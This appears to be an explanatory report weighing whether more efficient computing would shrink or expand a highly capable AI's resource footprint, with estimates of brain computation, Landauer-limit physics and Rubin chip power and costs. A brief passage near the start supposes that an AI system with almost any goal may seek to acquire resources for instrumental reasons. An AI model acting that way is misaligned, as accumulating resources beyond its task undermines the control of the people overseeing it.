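# Would more efficient computing reduce a highly capable AI's demand for resources?

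## The question and the quantities that decide it

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, which turn electricity into calculation and heat. They are wasteful by the standard of biology. A human brain uses about 20 watts, according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as New York state draws at its peak. People who think about the future of AI disagree sharply about what this gap means for the physical footprint of a highly capable system, which is the total power, chips, materials and land it would use. They make three claims.

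1. Inefficiency stops AI from growing far. The energy that a very capable system would need is more than anyone can supply.
2. Efficiency removes the need to grow. A very capable system would redesign its own hardware and software until it needed little, and would then have no reason to take more.
3. Efficiency makes growth more attractive. The more calculation a watt buys, the more a watt is worth to anyone with a use for calculation.

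Stiefel and Coggan (2023) make the most explicit case for the inefficiency claim in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They multiply four numbers: the 12 watts that one brain uses; 2.7 × 10¹³, for how many times more energy computer hardware needs to do what a brain does; the 8 billion brains that a superintelligence would have to match; and 3, for the margin by which it would have to beat them. The product is about 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. A system that only had to beat a single brain would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, still some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. They think superintelligence is out of reach for present-day semiconductors, but not impossible in principle. The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar argument in 2015, estimating that a computer with the capacity of one human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts).

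*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016), a reply to Krauss, supplies the premise of the claim that efficiency removes the need to grow. Sandberg argues that the brain's energy budget proves only that a system so efficient can exist, and that other systems might do the same mental work with far less energy or far more. This concerns how much energy a system could manage on. The claim also depends on whether the system would stop at that amount, which the essay doesn't address.

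The idea that efficiency makes growth more attractive has two versions, one about markets and one about AI systems. Economists have long studied the rebound effect, the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. Writers on AI risk add that a system with almost any goal may have instrumental reasons to acquire resources, since resources help with most things. The two versions need separate evidence, because we can learn little about what an AI system would do for its own purposes from customers buying more chatbot replies.

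### Two meanings of "constrains"

Energy can "constrain" an AI system in two senses that are easily confused. In the first, inefficiency stops the system from growing because power stations, chip factories and budgets limit the resources it can get, whatever its goals. In the second, efficiency removes the need to grow because the system's goals require no more resources. This second limit depends entirely on those goals and would hold even if electricity were unlimited. Similarly, a family may live in two rooms because it cannot afford a third or because two are enough. The two cases look the same from outside, but only in the first would a pay rise lead the family to get a third room.

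The actual footprint is the smaller of the two limits, and better hardware moves them in opposite directions. Suppose chips could do twice as many operations per joule. The same power station would then support twice the computation, which raises the limit on what the system can do with its supply. But a system with a fixed amount of computing to do would need half the power, which lowers the limit set by what it wants. Evidence that chips will improve a great deal therefore weakens the inefficiency claim and, if the amount of computing the system wants to do is fixed, strengthens the claim that it will need little.

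The claims that an AI is too inefficient to expand today and will later be too efficient to need more resources are reassuring together only if there is no period in between when the system is efficient enough to expand and still wants more than it has. Nothing in the physics of computing guarantees that. People who expect efficiency to make growth more attractive also reject the assumption that the system's ambitions are fixed.

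### Units

Energy is measured in joules. Lifting an apple one metre takes roughly one joule. Power is the rate of using energy, and a watt is one joule per second, so a 10-watt bulb uses 600 joules a minute. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Electricity meters measure energy in watt-hours, each equal to 3,600 joules. A megawatt is a million watts, a gigawatt is a billion and a terawatt is a thousand billion.

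Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.7 times 2.4. Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical reply from a free chatbot takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP and 0.6 watt-hours, less energy than the 10-watt bulb uses in five minutes. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second, they would need about three and a half hours to do the calculations for that reply. Training a leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, and they would need some 400 million years for that.

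Hardware efficiency connects the two kinds of unit. It is the number of operations that a machine carries out per joule. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, and dividing the one by the other gives about 80 billion FLOP per joule. (The same division for the chatbot reply would make the chips look worse than they are, because Ostrovsky's 0.6 watt-hours include a share of the energy that went into developing the model.)

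### Efficiency and footprint

Efficiency is always a ratio, per operation or per task. Footprint is a total. For the part of the footprint that consists of power, a simple identity ties the two together:

> power = tasks per second × operations per task ÷ operations per joule

The units cancel to joules per second, or watts. Operations per joule measures hardware efficiency. Operations per task measures software efficiency, which is higher when a system needs fewer operations to do a task to a given standard. Tasks per second measures how much anyone, human or machine, wants done. The identity is true by definition, so it cannot settle the dispute, but it shows which quantities each side needs evidence about.

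A hypothetical service handles 1,000 requests per second. Its software then improves until each request needs half the operations, its chips double their operations per joule, and its use grows tenfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per second | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations per task | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Operations per joule | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Energy per task | 1,000 joules | 250 joules |
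| Power | 1 megawatt | 2.5 megawatts |

Each task now uses a quarter of the energy it did, but the service draws two and a half times the power because it runs ten times as many tasks. With this efficiency gain, total power falls only if the number of tasks grows less than fourfold, and rises if it grows more than that.

Energy use per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year in recent years, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Yet the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. Taking both figures at face value and assuming an unchanged mix of tasks, the number of tasks would have grown fifteenfold in a year. Model providers reported only a threefold rise in active users. A change in the mix probably explains much of the difference, since video generation,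 long reasoning and agents (systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf) can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than a short text answer.

The identity separates the effects cleanly only if "task" means the same thing on both sides of the comparison. A user who moves from asking questions to requesting whole programs raises the operations per request, even while the software becomes more efficient at every job.

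A single company shows the same pattern. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* reports that the energy for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold over twelve months, while the company's electricity consumption grew 27 percent in 2024. It grew another 37 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), which cites the company's environmental report. The 33-fold figure covers only one kind of request, compares May 2024 with May 2025, and, as Google notes, has not been independently verified. The drop in energy per prompt was not enough to predict whether total consumption would rise or fall. The figures also don't show that efficiency caused the growth, since Google might have built nearly as much without it.

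The identity also helps show where Stiefel and Coggan disagree with Sandberg. The factor of 2.7 × 10¹³ in Stiefel and Coggan's equation combines operations per task and operations per joule. They can combine the two because they hold operations per task fixed. They argue that a machine as intelligent as a person must carry out the same amount of computation as a brain, and they explicitly rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming. Sandberg rejects this assumption. He points out that a computer sorts a thousand items in microseconds, a job that takes a person an hour, because the computer represents the problem far more compactly. If the same is true of thinking in general, the factor could shrink enormously without any change in the chips. But sorting is very different from thinking in general, and Sandberg himself says we cannot tell how much computation intelligence needs until we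 understand it.

### The Landauer limit

Operations per joule cannot rise without end, at least for computers of the ordinary kind. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. The Landauer limit is the least energy that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, can cost at a given temperature:

> minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg's essay gives 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for body temperature, less than half the correct value. Correcting this lowers his ceiling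 for a 20-watt brain from 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second to about 6.7 × 10²¹.

*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) gives the standard explanation of why erasing information normally releases heat. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states of the memory become one. But under the underlying laws of physics, different starting states always lead to different end states, and any process could in principle be reversed. The distinction lost from the memory must therefore be preserved in the motion of atoms in the chip and the air around it. Physicists measure the number of states open to a system by its entropy. Halving the memory's possible states lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, a rise of k ln 2 normally means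 that the surroundings receive kT ln 2 of heat.

This was theory for half a century before Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) tested it in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, using a fluorescent bead 200 nanometres across in water. A camera tracked the bead, and electrodes pushed it as though it sat in a landscape with two valleys, left for 0 and right for 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the ridge between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the ridge and removed the tilt, so that the bead ended on the right wherever it had started. For very slow cycles, the average work was 0.71 kT, with an uncertainty of 0.03 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the ridge in the same way but without the tilt. The bead could end up on either side, so no information was lost, and the work was 0.05 kT,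 close to the predicted zero.

The experiment also shows that the limit applies to averages, since individual cycles sometimes used less energy. Faster cycles used more, with an excess that grew roughly in proportion to speed, so erasure approaches the limit only when it is slow. The exact figure assumes a memory whose two states are alike. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a trap with unequal valleys in which a single erasure can take less than kT ln 2.

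The Landauer limit does not apply to computation that erases nothing. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews an experiment that moved electric charge across a resistor without destroying information, with an energy loss far below kT ln 2. Bennett points out that one can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of steps that each have an exact reverse, provided the machine keeps a copy of its input. Reversible computing designs use such steps, so the limit does not bind them at each step. For all other computation, the limit puts a ceiling on operations per joule. The more bits an operation erases, the lower this ceiling is, and an ordinary FLOP erases many.

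Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, builds the limit into a formula close to the power identity. He divides a system's power by a score for its performance on a set of tasks, and derives a lower bound on the result:

> watts per unit of intelligence ≥ (kT ln 2 × F) ÷ (α × τ)

F is the overhead that real hardware adds to the ideal minimum, α is the useful intelligence that each irreversible operation yields, and τ is how long the system runs. Better chips lower F and better algorithms raise α, much as they change operations per joule and operations per task. The derivation assumes that intelligence can grow at most in proportion to the number of irreversible operations, and Perrier concedes that work on this link is at an early stage. Even if he is right, his bound only limits a ratio. It has no term for how much intelligence anyone wants to run, so a system that exactly reaches the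 bound could be any size.

Judging the three claims therefore requires examining the terms one at a time. The report first considers how much the brain computes and how much electricity that computation would use on current hardware, and compares this with the electricity a system could actually obtain. It then covers the physical limits of better hardware, the savings possible from better software, how total demand changes as prices fall, and what a system's own goals would lead it to do with more compute. It ends with whether growth would go inward through miniaturization or outward through expansion.

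## Estimating how much the brain computes

The human brain is the only known system that can do everything a human mind does, so estimates of the computation that intelligence needs usually start there. Neurons do not carry out floating-point operations, so researchers have to estimate how many such operations would do the same job. Carlsmith (2020) attempted this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists, computer scientists and physicists.

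Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task a brain can. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Whether the computer would be conscious doesn't matter here. The number that is enough may also be higher than the minimum required. If an old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge across that river, but fewer might be enough too.

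He considered four methods.

| Method | Starting point | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between the brain's cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | A part of the brain whose job machines can partly do | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The brain's 20 watts and the Landauer limit | A ceiling of 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | The rate at which the brain moves information | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

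### Modelling the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a fibre that ends in synapses, its junctions with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. If that voltage gets high enough, the next neuron fires a spike too. The size of the voltage change, called the synapse's weight, varies from synapse to synapse.

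Cells do a great deal besides signalling, but what happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others. A program that gets the signals right can therefore leave out the rest. For the traffic at synapses, the calculation is:

> FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
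| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The synapse count comes from estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The firing rate is less certain. Recordings from living brains mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and they probably overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the active cells. Carlsmith relies more on estimates based on the brain's energy use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which by itself raises the estimate of the brain's computation at least a hundredfold.

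The simplest model of a synapse uses one FLOP per spike, to add the synapse's weight to the voltage of the next neuron. The figure of 100 allows for complications. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate includes 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith adds a margin for anything else he may have missed.

A program must also calculate when each neuron fires. This may take as much computation as the synapses do, even though synapses outnumber neurons at least a thousandfold, because the program may have to recalculate a neuron's state at every moment, whether or not a spike has arrived. A very simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds takes 10¹³ FLOP/s across all neurons. A model by Izhikevich, which he says can reproduce the known firing patterns, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin-Huxley model,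 a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than necessary and uses its figure as his upper estimate.

Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which changes the weights. One guide to this figure is gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, which roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. He adds nothing for the brain's other signalling channels, most of which are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. For example, a nerve ending may need some 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptide. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each required as much computation as a neuron, the total would not quite double. The overall range stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

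The weak step is the assumption that a neuron responds to its inputs in a fairly simple way. Beniaguev and colleagues tested something close to this in 2020 by training an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's calculation, about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the currents through one type of receptor from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so those currents were the reason a larger network was needed.

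Carlsmith treats the result as only suggestive, because a smaller network might do as well and the researchers had required very exact predictions of both voltage and spike times. He also points out that the computation needed to predict a system doesn't measure what the system can do. For example, predicting a hurricane can take a supercomputer, even though the hurricane can't perform the supercomputer's calculations.

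Some evidence supports lower estimates. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If large groups of neurons jointly represent a few quantities, a program could calculate those quantities without simulating the neurons, perhaps at far below 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more persuasive overall. Still, it's hard to be confident about any of this. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation of it that behaves like the real animal across a wide range of conditions.

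### Scaling up from a known part

Researchers using the functional method pick a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, count the machine's operations, and scale that count up to the whole brain, so they don't need to know how neurons work.

Estimates that scale up from one part of the nervous system usually start with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated it as a device for detecting edges and motion. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that each detection takes about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has a million fibres, with ten detections per second for each, so the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The estimate for the brain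 is therefore 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

Later estimates are higher. Two neural networks that predict the retina's output spikes would need roughly 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if scaled up to a full retina, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a brain. Moravec left out several things that the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different light levels, but it would be surprising if these accounted for a ten-thousandfold difference or more. Some of the gap probably arises because Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job, while the networks reproduce its output spike by spike.

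Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image, so matching the ten images per second that people can recognise takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle guesses are that 1 percent of the visual cortex does comparable work, and that a classifier would need 100 times more computation to classify images as well as a person. The visual cortex holds 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls the guesses "very made-up", and the estimate depends almost entirely on them.

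### The ceiling set by energy

The limit method estimates the most computation the brain's power supply could support. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second at body temperature. If every FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could reach about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this to about 10²¹ for operations on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ for the multiplier circuits that chips now use.

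This calculation gives only an upper bound, because nothing suggests that the brain computes with the minimum possible energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts it as a first-pass upper bound but expects it to overestimate the brain's computation substantially. A neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he expects this process to be very far from the energy limit. He notes, however, that ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of that limit. He expects neurons to be much less efficient, but he doesn't know.

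According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel is very convinced that the brain performs no more than about 10²² erasures per second, and thinks it very unlikely that its computation comes anywhere near the limit. One of his reasons is that most brain activity, such as the upkeep of cells, gives off heat without computing anything. Lennie's energy figures suggest that this reason is weak, since more than half of the cortex's energy goes to firing spikes and keeping neurons ready to fire. But Riedel also argues that biological signalling can itself be inefficient, sometimes using chemical gradients of billions of molecules to convey about five bits.

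Getting from erasures to FLOP/s takes another assumption, because reversible computing avoids most erasures, so a cap on erasures does not strictly cap computation. Riedel thinks computation and erasure go together in practice, because brains mostly work by discarding information. For example, the brain has to reduce the information from trillions of photons bouncing off an approaching rock to a decision about whether to dodge left or right. His argument also requires that a digital computer could simulate the brain's way of computing with modest overhead. He gives a small probability to this being false and says he would find that fairly shocking.

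If these assumptions hold, the limit method can rule out some extreme claims, such as that matching the brain takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s. But it gives no reason to think that the true figure is close to 10²¹.

### Communication bandwidth

A computer needs its processing and internal communication in rough balance, since processors sit idle if data reach them too slowly. The communication method therefore estimates the brain's processing from its internal communication. AI Impacts, a research group, measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a machine can follow links through a network, and estimated 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS for the brain. The computers it examined had 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, its processing is equivalent to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

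The ratio is the weak step in this estimate because it comes from a small number of machines, and a brain, which stores its memories where it computes, may have a very different ratio. Carlsmith reports the estimate but did not vet it.

### A working value of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Taking the four methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he puts the probability that more than 10²¹ is required below 10 percent. Someone could accept both estimates and still think there is a 40 percent chance that the requirement lies between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low numbers, and that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is sufficient than that it is necessary.

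Still, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a reasonable working value. It is the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale, and hardware that reaches it counts as one brain-equivalent. Any estimate of power or cost based on it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, with a smaller chance that it is too low by a factor of a million.

### Simulating a brain and matching its abilities

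Many published figures are far higher than 10¹⁵, most often because they are estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain in biological detail. Readers then mistake them for estimates of the computation needed to do what a brain can do.

Carlsmith shows how large the error can be using the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks roughly 10⁹ times per second. If engineers who had never seen a computer estimated the chip's power by allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick, they would get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so their estimate would be too high by a factor of 200,000. They would have estimated the computation needed to imitate the chip's parts, most of which matter only in combination.

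With brains, people can make the same mistake at many more levels. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing resources needed to run a whole brain at different levels of detail.

| What the program reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity in populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The cells' metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

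Every row describes the same brain, with the same abilities, but the computing required varies by a factor of 10²⁸ depending on how much detail is simulated.

Some figures of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or a few times that are estimates for simulating the brain, though they look like moderate estimates of its ability. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues gave more than 10¹⁸ in 2009 for running a human-scale simulation in real time, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram has given 10¹⁸ for a very detailed one. Changing a single assumption in the mechanistic method can produce such a number. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but some simulations update every synapse every millisecond. With 10¹⁵ synapses, 1,000 updates per second and one FLOP per update, the total is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. With six FLOP per update, it is 6 × 10¹⁸. If each synapse instead receives one spike per second and uses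 one FLOP per spike, the total is only 10¹⁵.

Almost all of the extra factor of 1,000 comes from computation for synapses where no spike has arrived. That computation would be justified if synapses change between spikes in ways that matter to the brain's performance, and Carlsmith concedes that his estimate would then be too low by a few orders of magnitude. Assuming a high firing rate can have a similar effect. At 100 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, 10¹⁵ synapses also require 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

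You can tell which kind of figure a paper offers from the quantities it multiplies. Warning signs include time steps, counts of ion channels, proteins or molecules, and the words "emulation" or "real-time simulation" near the number. If the paper gives only a total power demand, you can often work backwards to FLOP/s. Multiplying the brain's 12 watts by Stiefel and Coggan's factor of 2.7 × 10¹³ gives 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts of computer power. On hardware as efficient as the Frontier supercomputer, that would support about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or some 26 billion brain-equivalents. Sandberg and Bostrom allow about the same amount for simulating the metabolism of every cell.

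If a simulation of the brain would work, the computing it would need is an upper bound on what the brain's abilities require. That figure may also be the right one for someone who wants to copy a particular person's brain. But it is a mistake to present it as the least that an equally capable machine would need.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

Carlsmith assumes throughout that a computer has all the memory it needs and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Real machines often fall short on both. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic weights would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Izhikevich, who ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

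The estimates also cover only the computation needed to run a finished system. They include the learning that a brain does as it goes along, but not the computation needed to produce software that can learn or think so well in the first place. For AI systems, that amount can be much larger. The image classifier ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. At the working value, the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train a leading model would run one brain-equivalent for about 3,200 years, while a person's first thirty years come to about 10²⁴ FLOP.

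Data are another separate requirement. AlphaGo Zero, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, played about five million games of Go against itself during training. A person would have to play about 170 games a day for eighty years to match that.

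## Pricing the brain's computation on current hardware

Single chips reached the speed of one brain-equivalent, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, several years ago. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, performs up to 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, almost exactly one brain-equivalent, according to the company's datasheet. The speed doubles with sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20 watts.

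### From a bare chip to a working system

NVIDIA's 2026 chip, Rubin, does little better by this measure. NVIDIA lists 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers without sparsity, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives the chip's power as 2,300 watts. Each brain-equivalent then takes 575 watts, or 29 times the brain's power.

A Rubin chip can't run on its own, though, so NVIDIA sells it in racks of 72, together with 36 general-purpose processors, extra memory and networking. At the highest power setting, NVIDIA plans for 227 kilowatts per rack, or about 3,150 watts per Rubin chip. The 227 kilowatts is a limit for designing the cooling and wiring, and NVIDIA warns that it does not predict how much power a given job will draw.

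Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. This calculation assumes that they do useful work at 40 percent of their peak speed, which is a guess, and some jobs achieve far less. Cooling and power conversion use additional electricity. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI energy use, lists overheads from 9 percent at Google to an assumed 27 percent at the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy et al., 2026) gives a range of 10 to 50 percent. With 20 percent overhead, one brain-equivalent uses about 2.4 kilowatts.

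The choice of number format matters more than any of this. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, but circuits for shorter numbers are much smaller and use less energy.

| System | Watts per brain-equivalent | Multiple of the brain's 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip alone, peak speed, 16-bit | 700 | 35 |
| Rubin chip alone, peak speed, 16-bit | 575 | 29 |
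| With its share of the rack | 790 | 39 |
| Also at 40 percent of peak speed | 1,970 | 99 |
| Also with cooling and power conversion | 2,360 | 118 |
| The same system, 8-bit | 540 | 27 |
| The same system, 4-bit | 270 | 14 |
| The same system, 32-bit | 73,000 | 3,600 |
| The same system, 64-bit | 287,000 | 14,000 |

Nobody knows which row is right for a brain. Measurements of synapses suggest each stores about 4.7 bits, which favours the short formats, and language models can run with 4-bit weights. But the 40 percent assumption is less safe for short formats. Rubin does almost nine times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but its memory is no faster, so the chip is more likely to run short of data.

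Other estimates of the whole system's power needs fall on both sides of 2.4 kilowatts. Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much machine computation the world's energy could support, uses 10¹² FLOP per joule for real workloads, which gives 1 kilowatt. Ostrovsky reports that chips take less than half of the power in an AI data centre, which would raise the 2.4-kilowatt estimate to at least 2.9 kilowatts. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that complete AI systems use 10 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so a brain-equivalent would need 10 to 100 kilowatts. The low end of their range suits scientific supercomputers, which use 64-bit numbers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would need 17 kilowatts. The range looks too high for AI chips working with 16 bits or fewer.

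All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough, the same 16-bit system needs 24 watts, only a little more than the brain itself. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the system needs 236 kilowatts, slightly more than a full Rubin rack.

### Electricity and the price of the chip

NVIDIA does not publish a price for Rubin. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a chip costs $55,000 and a complete rack about $7.8 million, or $108,000 per chip including its share of the rest of the rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The investment bank Bernstein expects a higher rack price of $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

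The table uses the lower rack price and an assumed hardware life of five years. It uses an electricity price of 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a forecast of the average for American households in 2025.

| | Per Rubin chip | Per brain-equivalent (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, with share of rack | $108,000 | $68,000 |
| One year's share of the price | $21,700 | $13,500 |
| Electricity used in a year | 33,100 kWh | 20,700 kWh |
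| Cost of that electricity | $5,600 | $3,500 |

The hardware costs almost four times as much as the electricity. Large industrial buyers usually pay less for power than households do, which widens the gap. The two costs would be equal if electricity cost about 65 cents per kilowatt-hour, or if the rack lasted nearly 20 years. Utilization and number format don't affect the comparison, since changing either one scales both costs by the same factor.

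Together the two cost about $17,000 a year for one brain-equivalent, or just under $2 an hour. With 8-bit numbers, the total is about $3,900 a year. These totals exclude buildings, staff and software. Running a 20-watt device for a year at the same electricity price costs $29.

Electricity is a small share of the yearly cost of a brain-equivalent, even though AI hardware uses 118 times as much power as a brain. Halving the energy per operation, with nothing else changed, would lower that cost by only about 10 percent. Ostrovsky similarly argues that data centre builders who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, though they may still be unable to get enough of it.

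### The brain's operations per joule

Comparisons between chips and brains often use operations per joule, which equals operations per second per watt. The chip's figure comes from a specification. The brain's figure comes from dividing an estimate of its operations per second by its power use of 20 watts, so it is only as accurate as that estimate.

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of what engineers can still learn from brains, takes the simplest approach. (A MAC, or multiply-accumulate, is the multiplication and addition that make up most of a neural network's computation.) It counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse and divides the number of operations per second by the brain's power. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts, the result is 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Olin-Ammentorp admits that treating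 a synapse as a single multiplication is "undoubtedly reductive".

He then compares this with 170 AI accelerators, chips built for such work, from an existing survey. Most fall short of even the lower figure of 3.5 trillion. Some that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approach or exceed it, and he expects the remaining gap could close within a decade.

Other estimates of the brain's computation are much higher. Carlsmith's mechanistic range spans a factor of 10,000, and Sharma uses the upper half of it. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range. The next table compares each figure with a single Rubin chip, which at peak speed performs 7.6 trillion 8-bit operations per joule.

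| Estimate for the brain | Operations per joule | Comparison with Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 5 × 10¹¹ | The chip is 15 times better |
| Olin-Ammentorp, low end | 3.5 × 10¹² | The chip is 2 times better |
| Olin-Ammentorp, high end | 3.5 × 10¹³ | The brain is 5 times better |
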